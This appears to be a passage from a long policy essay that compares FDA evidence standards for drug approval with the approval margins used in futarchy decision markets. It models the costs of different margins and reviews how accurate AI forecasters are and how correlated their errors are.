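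The vouchers changed the speed of review but not the legal standard of evidence, so they don't show what happens when the bar is lowered. They did show how discretion can weaken trust in a faster process. Political appointees sat on the council that oversaw the reviews, and critics suspected that companies got vouchers for meeting the president's demands on drug prices. *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026) quotes Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor, who called the program "the worst of both worlds." She saw a serious risk of political influence and perhaps little benefit, since many of the drugs might have qualified for other fast reviews.

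The FDA is also considering different standards of evidence for rare diseases, some of which have fewer patients nationwide than a conventional trial needs. In February it issued draft guidance for treatments tailored to so few patients that randomized trials are not feasible. In October it announced a broader Rare Disease Framework Initiative, under which it would base its evidence requirements on the disease and on how much evidence a small population can provide.

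This is close to the case for thresholds that vary with the stakes, although the initiative is only a plan and contains no formula. MichBio, an industry association, notes in *FDA's Rare Disease Framework* that the initiative does not create an approval route and that comments are due on December 11. It also warns that patients' willingness to accept risk is not evidence that a drug works. The initiative is partly meant to make the FDA more consistent, because the agency already allows flexible evidence for rare diseases but applies that flexibility unevenly.

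All of these plans depend on experienced staff. Layoffs and early retirements in 2025 left the agency short of people, and it had more than 1,000 open jobs in November (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). A fixed rule of two successful trials is fairly easy to apply. Judging whether one trial and other evidence are convincing takes more expertise, and so does making companies finish their confirmatory trials.

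### What would show whether one trial is enough

Nobody can yet measure the effects of the one-trial default. The policy is ten months old and pivotal trials often take years, so the drugs the FDA is approving now come from trials planned under the old expectations. Most new drugs already relied on one trial, and the changes in leadership and staffing may also have affected approvals over the same months.

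The first evidence will probably come from trial registries. If the policy is working as intended, more companies should plan a single pivotal trial in fields where the FDA usually wanted two. The number of drugs entering pivotal trials should also rise. Researchers could test whether the policy caused the rise by comparing those fields with cancer, where single trials were already normal.

It will take longer to find out whether more ineffective drugs are being approved. Withdrawals are a poor measure, since an ineffective drug can stay on sale for decades. It would be better to test approved drugs again and compare those that had passed one trial with those that had passed two. Some of these new trials may happen anyway if regulators in other countries keep asking for two trials.

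Even that comparison would need many drugs. Suppose one candidate in five works and every trial has 90% power. In a new trial, about 19% of the drugs approved on one trial would fail, compared with 10% of those approved on two. Nearly all the failures in the second group would be drugs that work, since a trial with 90% power misses one working drug in ten. Detecting the difference between the groups reliably would take about 270 drugs in each. The FDA approves around 50 new drugs a year, so collecting both groups from new approvals would take more than a decade. If the new trials were large enough to have 98% power, each group would need only about 115 drugs.

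An industry expert told Al-Faruque that the government should reverse the policy or add controls if safety problems increase over the next five years or so. Five years might be enough to notice a rise in common side effects, but it is too short to rule out a rare disaster like Vioxx. Five years of monitoring would also show little about whether the safe drugs work, unless the government pays to test them again, as it did with the drugs in CAST.

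## What a margin costs in a decision market

Traders will almost never put exactly the same price on welfare with a proposal and welfare without it, so a government that relied on decision markets would need a rule for how large the gap must be before it acts. Nobody has run a country this way, so the available rules come from Hanson's writings and from crypto projects, and a model is the only way to estimate the losses they would cause.

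### Rules proposed and in use

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2000) proposed that a policy become law when markets "clearly estimate" that it would raise national welfare. His example of a clear estimate is a gap of at least twice the bid-ask spread in both markets, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. The spread is the difference between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, and it is usually wide when few people trade. Anyone could propose a policy for a $100,000 fee, and would get ten times that back if the policy passed.

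Hanson has also suggested a milder reform with the opposite default. The legislature would still pass bills, and markets would block a bill only if they clearly estimated that it would lower welfare. When the two prices are close, a bill fails under full futarchy but becomes law under the milder reform.

MetaDAO, an organization on the Solana blockchain, uses decision markets to govern itself and other crypto projects. Its markets forecast the price of a project's token, which works much like a share price. Trading in a proposal's "pass" and "fail" tokens lasts three days. The research firm Delphi Digital reports that a proposal passes only if the average "pass" price ends at least 3% above the average "fail" price. One proposal, to build a site where joke currencies could use decision markets, attracted record trading and failed. Bankless' *the beauty of futarchy* also gives the threshold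 as 3%, but Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview* reports that each project chooses its own when it sets up the system.

A 3% hurdle is high for everyday decisions. If a project is worth $50 million, a proposal must add $1.5 million to pass. Spending $200,000 on something worth $600,000 would add $400,000, or 0.8%, so the market would reject it even if every trader agreed about the benefit. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* concludes that these markets suit only decisions significant enough to move the token's price.

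*Practical Futarchy Setup*, a plan for a crypto exchange, would raise the margin for controversial proposals. It measures controversy by the share of tokens that holders have split into "accepted" and "denied" versions to trade. If holders had split half the tokens, the accepted price would have to be more than double the denied price for the proposal to pass. The plan is meant to protect holders who aren't paying attention, but a large holder could split tokens just to block a proposal. Its designers suggest charging a fee to make such vetoes expensive.

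### Passing proposals unless the market objects

*Futarchy*, a note about MetaDAO, suggests passing proposals by default and blocking one only if the fail price exceeds the pass price by some factor. When a good proposal is about to pass, a "pass" token is worth about the same as an ordinary token, so a supporter who pays more for it hands a profit to the seller and would do better to buy ordinary tokens. Someone pushing a harmful proposal, however, must keep the pass price above what the token will be worth, and everyone else can sell at that price. The note concludes that the markets are better at stopping bad proposals than at passing good ones.

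The argument overlooks the fail price, which the rule compares with the pass price. A good proposal can also open a gap between the two by making failure look worse, which Delphi Digital gives as the reason for having a separate fail market. But a trader who lowers the fail price earns nothing if the proposal passes, because the market cancels those trades. Supporters of good proposals may therefore still trade too little.

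MetaDAO's experience gives the suggestion some support. In an interview reported in Solana Compass' *How MetaDAO Became Solana's Breakout Token Launchpad*, Kollan House, who works on the project, put the markets' IQ at about 80. He thinks they can stop a project from destroying a $220 million treasury but may not be ready to make executive decisions. They have made some, though. Bankless reports that the market once approved destroying some of MetaDAO's tokens against the team's wishes, and that another project used a market to decide to close down and refund its holders.

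Passing by default also requires somebody to notice every bad proposal, a weakness it shares with the old 60-day rule for drug applications. Hanson's *Futarchy Details* warns that if proposals come too often, traders can't attend to them all and bad ones may pass. He would limit the number by auctioning regular slots for proposals.

### Reasons for a margin

A margin can keep a government from acting on noise in the prices, picking the policies that traders have most overestimated, adopting a proposal whose backers have pushed up its price, or making a change it can't undo. It protects only weakly against manipulation, because a backer who stands to gain enough can buy tokens until the price clears the margin. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* shows this for a margin of 2%.

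Hanson recommends caution mainly because prices are noisy when few people trade. If a market failed to exist, he writes, the worst result would be "a failure to change the status quo when it should change." That is a false rejection, which can do serious harm. He also argues that a market with real power over policy would soon attract more traders, some trying to influence the decision and others trying to profit from them. If he is right, the main reason for a margin is weakest for the most important policies.

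### Strength of evidence and size of effect

MetaDAO's hurdle is a 3% margin on the predicted gain, whether the market is calm or erratic. Hanson's bid-ask rule is closer to an evidence threshold, because the required gap is larger when prices are less reliable. A proposal would need a gap of 1% with spreads of 0.5%, and 8% with spreads of 4%.

*Futarchy Details* proposes a more exact evidence threshold. A statistician would fit a model in which each observed price is a real price plus noise. The organization would then approve the proposal only if the model gave enough confidence that the final gap was not due to chance.

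If we know the amount of noise, we can convert one kind of rule into the other. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the forecast noise and *z* the cut-off score, 1.96 for a 2.5% threshold. Then

margin = *z* × *s*.

If better forecasting cuts the noise from $100 billion to $30 billion, the margin equivalent to a 2.5% threshold falls from $196 billion to $59 billion.

A fixed margin, by contrast, becomes stricter as forecasts improve. If the noise is $100 billion, a useless policy clears a $100 billion margin about 16% of the time. If the noise falls to $30 billion, it clears the same margin about once in 2,300 times. A government that left its margin unchanged through such an improvement would end up, without deciding to, with a far stricter evidence threshold than the FDA's.

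A margin on size would still make sense if traders ignored some of the costs of changing the law. But Hanson points out that traders should already include the disruption from a new policy in their forecasts. They do leave out the cost of evaluating the proposal, because people pay it whether or not the proposal passes, and Hanson would cover that cost with the proposal fee.

### An illustrative model of the best margin

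The following model is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real market. A value of 1 can be read as $100 billion of welfare.

- The true effects of proposed policies follow a bell curve with mean *u* and standard deviation *t*.
- The market's forecast of each effect is the true effect plus noise, which has mean zero and standard deviation *s*.
- Each adopted policy also does an expected harm *c* that the forecast misses.

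Forecasts vary partly because policies differ and partly because of noise. The share of the variation that reflects real differences is

*k* = *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²).

If the market forecasts an effect *f*, the best estimate of the true effect lies between *f* and the average for all proposals:

expected effect = *u* + *k*(*f* − *u*).

The government should adopt the policy if this exceeds *c*. Setting the two equal and solving for *f* gives the best margin,

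*m* = *u* + (*c* − *u*) / *k*.

Suppose that *t* = 1, *u* = −0.2 and *c* = 0, so the average proposal does slight harm and the forecasts miss nothing. If the noise is as large as the real differences between policies (*s* = 1), then *k* is 0.5 and the best margin is −0.2 + 0.2/0.5 = 0.2. A policy with a forecast of 0.2 has an expected effect of zero, so the government is indifferent between adopting and rejecting it. With more accurate forecasts (*s* = 0.3), *k* is about 0.92 and the best margin is only 0.02.

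To see what other margins cost, we need the average gain per proposal. For a margin *M*, it is

(*u* − *c*) × Q(*z*) + *t*√*k* × φ(*z*), where *z* = (*M* − *u*) / √(*t*² + *s*²).

Here φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Q(*z*) is the area under the curve above *z*, which is also the share of proposals adopted. The table shows how much of the attainable gain each rule loses compared with the best margin.

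| Rule | Noisy forecasts (*s* = 1) | Accurate forecasts (*s* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 1% | less than 0.1% |
| Margin of 1 | 19% | 41% |
| Margin of 2 | 63% | 87% |
| 2.5% evidence threshold | 61% | 17% |

In this model, the loss from a fixed margin grows as forecasts improve, while the loss from a fixed evidence threshold shrinks. Having no margin causes very little loss in either case, because the mistakes it allows mostly involve policies with effects close to zero.

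With the larger margin of 2, better forecasts can leave the country worse off. Out of every 1,000 proposals, the government gains 72 units from noisy forecasts but only 38 from accurate ones. Noise lifts about 6% of proposals over the margin, while fewer than 2% get through when forecasts are accurate. Many of the 6% are moderately good policies that an accurate forecast would have put at about 1.

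### When a larger margin is right

The best margin depends on the quality of the proposals. If the average proposal has an effect of −1 instead of −0.2, the best margin for noisy forecasts is 1, and having no margin would be worse than adopting nothing. But with accurate forecasts, the best margin is still only 0.09, and a government that kept its margin at 1 would lose 55% of the attainable gain.

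The model also assumes that traders don't correct for noise themselves, but good traders would. If they know that most proposals do slight harm and that their own information is unreliable, they will shade their bids, and the price will already be the best estimate of the true effect. The best margin is then *c*, or zero if the forecasts miss nothing.

Adding a margin to this correction counts the noise twice. With fully shaded prices, a margin of 1 loses about 70% of the attainable gain when information is poor and 47% when it is good. The claim that a fixed margin loses more as forecasts improve therefore holds for noise that traders have left in the price, but not for uncertainty they have already allowed for. Real prices probably contain some of each. The assumption matters less when forecasts are accurate, since a margin of 1 then loses between 41% and 47% of the gain either way.

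### Choosing the default

The formula also shows when a government should pass proposals unless the market objects. If the average proposal does more good (*u*) than the harm that forecasts miss (*c*), the best margin is below *c* and can be negative. With *u* = 0.5, *c* = 0 and noisy forecasts, the best margin is −0.5. The government should then adopt even a policy that the market expects to do slight harm, because the forecast is probably too pessimistic.

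The next table compares Hanson's two defaults under noisy forecasts, with "clearly" taken to mean a gap of 1. It again shows the share of the attainable gain that each rule loses.

| Average effect of a proposal | Enact only if the forecast is above 1 | Enact unless the forecast is below −1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 19% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 2% |

The veto rule therefore suits proposals that someone has already screened well. A legislature might do that, although Hanson's case for futarchy rests on the claim that democracies often pass harmful laws. Proposals under his enactment rule would be weaker, because anyone could submit one. The $100,000 fee would deter few people, since a proposer who might get $1 million back would profit on average if the chance of approval were above 10%.

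The choice of default matters much less if forecasts are accurate and the government adjusts the margin. When *s* is 0.3, the best margin is 0.02 for the weaker proposals and about −0.05 for the better ones.

### Good policies that show a small gap

A margin can block a valuable policy because traders expect the government to adopt it eventually. Suppose a policy is worth $300 billion, but traders see an 80% chance that the government will adopt it soon even if it fails today. Rejecting it today then loses only about 20% of its value, so the gap between the two prices is about $60 billion, which falls short of a $100 billion margin. In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson suggests first asking the market to approve a commitment not to adopt the policy for a long time if it fails in the next round. The gap for the policy itself would then reflect most of its value. But the commitment is risky, because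 a chance dip in the price during that round could delay a good policy for years.

No small policy can clear the margin on its own, so Hanson suggests bundling them. For instance, a government could propose a general rule to build any stadium that markets expected to raise regional welfare. *Practical Futarchy Setup* likewise expects markets to decide who makes small choices, rather than the choices themselves. Bundling gets many small improvements past the margin, but regional welfare leaves out effects on the rest of the country, so the bundle could also approve policies that a national market would have rejected.

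Some of the worries behind a margin can be addressed with a smaller loss. For example, the two conditional prices may not show what a policy would cause. Suppose a company's board will decide whether to keep its chief executive, and the board knows more than the traders do. The price if the executive stays may be high only because the board would keep a good one. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* recommends letting the market make the decision directly, at a fixed time. He would also randomly reject about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass, so that traders have to consider what would happen without a policy even when it looks good. Random rejection would lose about 5% of the gain, far less than a margin of 1 loses in the model.

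### Harms that the forecast misses

The strongest reason for a margin is that policies may do harm that the market doesn't predict. Traders may overlook a rare disaster, or the official measure of welfare may leave out something that people value. If this harm averages 0.5 per adopted policy, and the average proposal again has an effect of −0.2, the best margin rises to 1.2 for noisy forecasts and 0.56 for accurate ones. The table gives the net gain from 1,000 proposals.

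| Margin | Noisy forecasts | Accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | −31 | 78 |
| 1 | 58 | 110 |
| 2 | 42 | 29 |
| Best (1.2 or 0.56) | 60 | 130 |

With noisy forecasts and no margin, the government does worse than if it had never adopted anything. A margin of 1, which looked wasteful when the forecasts included every harm, is now close to the best. Better forecasts still lower the best margin, but never below 0.5 in this example, because they still leave out the same harm.

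The margin reduces this harm only by reducing the number of policies adopted. Suppose each policy has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does 50 units of harm, an average of 0.5 units per policy. With noisy forecasts, raising the margin from 0.2 to 1.2 cuts adoptions from 389 to 161 per 1,000 proposals, and expected disasters from about 3.9 to 1.6. The government gives up 228 policies to avoid two or three disasters, and each policy it still adopts is as likely to cause a disaster as before.

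Looking for dangerous policies directly would work better, just as larger safety trials might have caught the danger of Vioxx. Suppose a separate review catches half of the dangerous proposals and wrongly blocks one in 20 of the others. The best margin then falls from 1.2 to about 0.7, and the net gain rises from 60 units to about 103. Real reviewers might do worse, and the review would cost something, but even a mediocre test for danger can be worth more than fine-tuning the margin.

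A high margin might even favor dangerous policies. In the model, the missing harm is unrelated to the forecast. But policies with very large predicted gains often make the largest changes, and large changes may have more unexpected effects. Hanson acknowledges the related problem that markets will favor policies that raise measured welfare, including those that do so by increasing the measurement error. Such a policy could have a predicted gain large enough to clear any margin.

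Hanson's proposal partly guards against such flaws with a second market, which would forecast the policy's effect on welfare as the government will define it a year later. This market could veto the policy if the forecast was clearly negative. Someone who noticed a flaw in the current definition could bet that elected representatives would correct it. Unlike a margin, this safeguard targets a particular kind of bad policy, but it works only if someone notices the flaw in time.

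### Letting the market loosen its own rule

Hanson thinks the initial choice of margin may not matter much, because traders could use a cautious rule to approve a less cautious one. If the basic rule required a gap to last a year, for example, traders could approve a second rule that required only a week. Different starting rules might then lead to nearly the same practice.

The model partly supports him. With noisy forecasts and no missing harm, lowering the margin from 1 to 0.2 gains about 0.036 units per proposal. If the new rule will apply to at least 28 proposals, the total gain is more than 1, so the reform would pass under the old margin. With accurate forecasts, nine proposals are enough. Traders would have to forecast the effects of a whole system of decisions, which is harder than forecasting the effects of one policy, but they would have a reason to try because of the stakes.

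The same process is dangerous if the margin exists because of harm that traders overlook. Suppose again that the missing harm is 0.5 and the margin is 1.2, the best choice for noisy forecasts. Traders who don't see the harm expect a gain of about 0.053 per proposal from lowering the margin to 0.2. The reform passes once it covers 23 proposals, but it wipes out the entire net gain of 60 units per 1,000 proposals. Hanson says that markets should not be allowed to approve proposals that substantially change how welfare is measured. A margin meant to cover harms that traders overlook would need the same protection, so voters or their representatives would have to set it.

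## How far the drug record applies to government by AI forecasts

Someone who wants small margins could argue from the drug record like this:

1. Strict drug approval, which refuses by default, has done serious harm that few people noticed.
2. A decision market with a large margin also refuses by default.
3. The conditions that made refusal harmful with drugs would exist in the market too.
4. A large margin would bring no more benefit in return than strict drug approval has.

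A large margin would then probably do more harm than good. The evidence for the first premise is fairly good on lost drugs but much weaker on lost lives, since Gieringer's method gives estimates from 2,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade. People who want large margins can also cite drug cases, such as Vioxx. Which side the record supports depends on how closely a decision market resembles drug approval.

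### Features that decision markets share with drug approval

People seldom notice the harm from refusing a policy. A patient who dies for lack of an unapproved drug at least has a diagnosis, and patients abroad may have taken the drug. Someone who can't afford a home because a decision market rejected a housing law has no reason to connect the two.

Officials who run a decision market would get more blame for visible failures than for missed opportunities, as FDA officials do. But they set the margin for every policy, while an FDA reviewer decides on one drug. After one notorious failure, they could raise the margin for every policy, much as Congress tightened the rules for every drug after the deaths of 1937 and again after thalidomide.

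A single margin is also too strict for some decisions and too lenient for others when the stakes differ, just as a single evidence threshold is for pancreatic and prostate cancer. A margin of $100 billion would block a cheap, reversible change worth $50 billion but allow an irreversible one with a forecast gain of $150 billion and a small chance of ruin.

The default also protects bad laws, as it protected Makena. Even if every trader agreed that an old law was costing the country $80 billion, a $100 billion margin would keep it in force. The government could exempt repeals from the margin, but small price movements might then trigger a law's repeal soon after it passed.

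### Where the analogy breaks down

Companies test drugs on people before approval, but a policy can win in a decision market without ever having been tried. A forecast about an untried policy resembles doctors' hopes for the heart-rhythm drugs before CAST, so caution is more justified for untried policies than for drugs that have passed a trial.

But a margin doesn't require anyone to run a trial. Kapczynski defends the ban on unapproved drugs because it makes companies pay for evidence. Someone proposing a policy might run a pilot to persuade traders, but they can't patent the policy, and the reward Hanson suggested for a successful proposal was only $1 million. A margin therefore probably produces less evidence than the FDA's threshold, which supports the fourth premise.

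Tabarrok's case for a low approval bar is weaker for policies than for drugs, because citizens cannot decline a law the way patients can decline a drug. Temporal's *Futarchy as Trustless Joint Ownership* explains that in crypto projects, token holders who dislike a proposal can sell their tokens to its supporters in the "pass" market, at a price the sellers consider too high. The sale takes effect only if the proposal passes. Citizens have no comparable exit, and Temporal concedes that the paper's arguments do not carry over directly to government policy.

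A drug mostly harms the people who take it, but a policy can damage things that the welfare measure leaves out. Temporal gives the example of a lending project that has tokens worth $10 million and holds $100 million of other people's deposits. A proposal to steal the deposits would make the tokens more valuable, so a market that forecasts the token price would approve it. A national market could likewise approve a policy that damages something voters value but the official measure omits, and requiring a margin wouldn't prevent this if the measured gain was large.

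Wardell found the drug lag by comparing the United States with Britain. A country with one national decision market has no such comparison for most of its policies. Other countries might provide one. But if their markets relied on the same few AI models, they would tend to reject the same policies, and nobody would see what those policies could have done.

### Fewer outcomes to learn from

Nobody learns what a rejected policy would have done, so a larger margin leaves forecasters with fewer results to learn from.

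The earlier model had 1,000 proposals, with an average effect of −0.2 and noisy forecasts. Suppose that the forecasts miss an average harm of 0.5 units per policy. Because so many other things affect national welfare, suppose also that researchers can measure each policy's effect only with a standard error of 5 units. They would need about 800 adopted policies to detect the missed harm at the usual levels of significance and power.

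| Margin | Adopted per 1,000 proposals | Proposals needed to detect the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 444 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 198 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 60 | 13,000 |

Because a country is a single subject with no control group, learning is slow even without a margin and close to impossible with a margin of 2.

Traders also have little reason to study a proposal that will probably fail, since the operator will cancel their bets on its effects if it does. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that election markets were generally more accurate than forecasts based on polls. The exception was a set of markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days on the exchange Kalshi. Few people traded, and accuracy suffered. If a high margin lets few proposals pass, traders could lose interest and prices could get noisier, which would seem to justify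 the high margin.

AI traders may weaken this effect because they are cheap to run. A government could also ask an AI system about a rejected policy without holding a market. But nobody could check the answer, so lower costs solve only part of the problem.

### How accurate AI forecasters are

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as expert humans on ordinary questions about future events. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses an index on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) typically score 68.9, the best specialized AI systems 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8. General-purpose models without special tuning score over 61.

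Half of the benchmark's questions concern data such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often require judgment about one-off events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that AI had matched the superforecasters on the data questions in May and that one system had since slightly outperformed them on the other half.

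The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI models with a human score that stays fixed. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in making this objection, but the institute also says the adjustment gets less reliable over time.

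Head-to-head contests avoid that problem and have similar results. The forecasting site Metaculus has ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026 they trailed by 0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), though four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. In the spring contest the bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, but Metaculus warns that these samples were small.

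It is harder to show that AI can beat a market. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, tested whether any of 527 entries, including the superforecasters, improved on that price. After correction for the number of tests, none clearly did, and 442 did worse. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 on these questions when given the price and 51.5 without it.

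This matters for a market dominated by AI, because AI traders couldn't rely on prices set by humans for their accuracy. But newer systems seem to depend on those prices less. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight recent models on 287 questions dated July 1, 2026. The models could search only material published before that date, and the search tool blocked prediction-market sites. On the 54 questions with a price on the exchange Polymarket, the leading models matched the market, and the best three scored slightly above it.

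Even so, the best model scored only about 58 on the same 50-to-100 index over all the questions. On about a quarter of them, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50% would have. The questions resolved within months and covered things like the next GDP figure, central bank decisions and product launches. A decision market has to forecast how a law will affect national welfare over years.

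### Forecasting the effect of a policy

About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, the kind decision markets use, than on ordinary ones. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), experts there say AI has improved but is probably still behind top superforecasters. They would not guess how it compares with an average smart person, and are working on a benchmark to find out.

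Nobody can score both branches of a conditional forecast in the real world, so the institute also uses a strategy game called Freeciv. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, copied a saved game, changed one thing, such as a civilization's form of government, and let the game continue. Telling models about the change improved their forecasts, but the altered game was still much harder to predict. In one check, Claude Opus 4.5's average squared error was 0.169 for the original game and 0.360 for the altered one. Forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25. This was a small pilot with now-outdated models, so late-2026 systems may do much better.

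In the same project, models forecast the size of a civilization's treasury. Their forecasts included a low figure that the treasury was supposed to have only a 10% chance of falling below. At the longest horizons, it fell below that figure about half the time. If policy forecasts have the same flaw, they will miss many of the disasters that a large margin is meant to guard against.

Forecasts can also underestimate the effect of an intervention. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested models that extend series of numbers, which are not language models, on two physical systems whose controls had been set at random. The models predicted only a fifth to a half of the true effect of changing the controls. If a decision market had the same bias, its prices would differ by only $20 billion to $50 billion for a policy worth $100 billion. A $100 billion margin would then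 block policies worth less than $200 billion if the forecasts captured half the effect, or less than $500 billion if they captured a fifth. This would be a reason to use a smaller margin or to correct the forecasts.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Averaging many forecasts helps when their errors are independent, because the errors tend to cancel. But AI systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 questions to three models from different companies and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors.

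That figure exaggerates the problem, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this by counting how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It found higher correlations between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so the problem may get worse as AI improves.

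*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the formula for the loss. If each of *N* forecasts has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, then

variance of the average = σ²/*N* + ρσ² × (*N* − 1)/*N*.

As *N* grows, this approaches ρσ² instead of zero. On questions asking models to estimate quantities, the correlation was between 0.70 and 0.95. At 0.8, averaging any number of models reduces the variance no more than averaging 1.25 independent ones would. Averaging does not reduce any bias that all the models share.

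Suppose that each system's forecast of a policy's effect has an error with a standard deviation of $100 billion, and that the errors of any two systems have a correlation of 0.8. The average of 1,000 systems still has a standard deviation of about $89 billion, so a 2.5% evidence threshold requires a margin of about $175 billion. But a statistician who estimated the noise from how much the systems disagreed, and treated them as independent, would require a margin of less than $3 billion. Hanson's rules based on the bid-ask spread or on price fluctuations have the same weakness, because when AI traders all make the same mistake, prices fluctuate little and the required margin is small.

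This is the strongest argument for a margin set independently of market prices, but it applies only to shared errors about the policy's effect. An error that raises both forecasts equally, such as too much optimism about the economy, disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Nobody has measured how correlated errors about the policy's effect are. One trader who knows better can also bet heavily against the rest, so the market price isn't a simple average of traders' forecasts.

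A large margin, however, reduces the reward for correcting shared pessimism. If a trader sees that the others underrate a policy but can't push the price over the margin, the policy isn't adopted and the operator refunds the bets, so the trader earns nothing. A trader who sees that the others overrate an adopted policy can collect when the outcome is known. Shared pessimism would therefore tend to last longer than shared optimism, just as false rejections of drugs last longer than dangerous approvals.

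Adding more AI systems is not a solution either. In the summer Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, a much wider gap than for the ten best bots. Many of the extra bots were worse forecasters, so the result is weak evidence about shared errors, but it shows that having many traders does not guarantee accurate forecasts.

### Whether conditional prices show what a policy causes

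Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast may not show what a policy would cause. Critics of futarchy point out that a policy's adoption can reveal something about the state of the country, and that traders have to price in that information.

Take a bank bailout that would raise GDP by $200 billion. The economy is equally likely to be sound or weak, and GDP will be $1 trillion lower if it is weak. Suppose that the government would adopt the bailout 80% of the time in a weak economy and 20% of the time in a sound one. Adoption then means an 80% chance that the economy is weak, and rejection means a 20% chance. The predicted effect is

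$200 billion − (0.8 − 0.2) × $1,000 billion = −$400 billion.

The market would reject a good bailout because bailouts usually come with bad news. A wasteful monument could pass if governments build monuments only in good times. A margin might stop the monument, but it would make the good bailout even harder to pass.

Hanson's remedy is to let the market decide at a fixed time, so that traders already know nearly everything that goes into the decision. The critics answer that traders know different things, so each still learns from the final price what the others believe. If so, the bias is worst when information is widely scattered, which is also when markets are most useful.

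Hanson's random rejection of 5% of successful proposals helps only slightly. In the bailout example, it changes the predicted effect from −$400 billion to about −$371 billion. A more drastic fix is to decide 5% of proposals by coin toss and pay out bets only on those. The forecast would then be the correct $200 billion, because the coin toss doesn't depend on the state of the economy. But the operator would refund bets on the other 95%, so a company that stood to gain from a policy could push up the policy's price at little risk.

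Another possible reply uses AI. Alexander suggests asking for forecasts under every combination of relevant background conditions, such as whether a recession has begun, and comparing cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for human forecasters but feasible for AI. At least one company tries something similar, though no study has tested how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a condition that matters.

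If AI traders all read the same sources, they will learn little from a policy's adoption, so this selection bias should shrink. But they will also be more likely to make the same mistakes. A government can't count on AI traders being both diverse enough to cancel out one another's mistakes and well informed enough to remove the selection bias. Drug trials avoid both problems by assigning treatment at random and measuring the results.

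### Drug reforms as market rules

A government could scale the margin to the stakes, as Montazerhodjat and Lo would scale the evidence threshold to the disease. A reversible local policy might need no margin, while an irreversible national one would need a large margin and a separate review for rare disasters. Proposers would probably try to get around this by dividing a big policy into small ones or calling a permanent change temporary. Someone would also have to judge the stakes, and in the drug model, modest changes to such judgments greatly changed the best threshold.

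Decision deadlines would prevent proposals from waiting indefinitely, as user-fee deadlines did for drug applications. A fixed date also fits Hanson's remedy for selection bias. But if traders haven't studied a proposal by the deadline, the default outcome applies, so a flood of proposals could either bury good ones or let bad ones through. Using an average price causes a further problem. Temporal notes that a trader who first looks at one of MetaDAO's markets on its last day may disagree strongly with the average but be unable to change it.

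Recognizing results from other countries would restore some of the comparisons that exposed the drug lag. If a policy had worked in several similar countries, the market could require a smaller margin. Making companies repeat trials at home contributed to Japan's long delays. With policies, though, the countries that adopt a law often differ from those that don't, so a law that worked in one country may not work in another. Governments might also wait for others to go first, since they could benefit as Americans did when British patients took practolol before them. The rule should count only measured outcomes, because another country's forecast may come from the same AI models.

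The economist Charles Manski has proposed partial approval for drugs. The FDA would let a company sell a limited quantity of a promising drug while a long trial continued, then expand or end sales according to the results. His reasoning applies when officials know the range of possible effects but not the odds. If a policy could do harm of up to *a* or good of up to *b*, the share of the country that keeps the largest possible regret as small as possible is

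*b* / (*a* + *b*).

For a policy that could cost the country $100 billion or gain it $300 billion, the share of the country adopting it is 75%. Refusing the policy everywhere could forgo $300 billion, and adopting it everywhere could lose $100 billion. Partial adoption limits both the possible loss and the possible forgone gain to $75 billion. If the government chose the adopting regions at random, the other regions would serve as a control group, so partial adoption would also provide evidence of the policy's effects, which a margin does not.

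Partial adoption can't work for policies that are hard to divide, such as a treaty or an interest rate, and people and businesses may move between regions. There are also few regions to compare. If 38 American states adopted a policy and 12 didn't, a simple comparison would reliably detect an effect only if it were at least about nine-tenths as large as the usual spread between states. A drug trial with 390 patients per group can detect an effect a fifth as large as the spread between patients. People could dispute weak results, and a temporary policy could become permanent, as some accelerated approvals nearly did. An expiry date would help if the legislature didn't keep extending it.

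Finally, the government could publish counts of both harmful rejections and failed adoptions. To estimate the number of harmful rejections, it could adopt a random tenth of the proposals with forecasts between zero and the margin. In the model with noisy forecasts and a margin of 1, about 246 of every 1,000 proposals fall in that range. Their average benefit is about 0.14 units, so adopting some of them should do no net harm on average unless the forecasts miss some harm.

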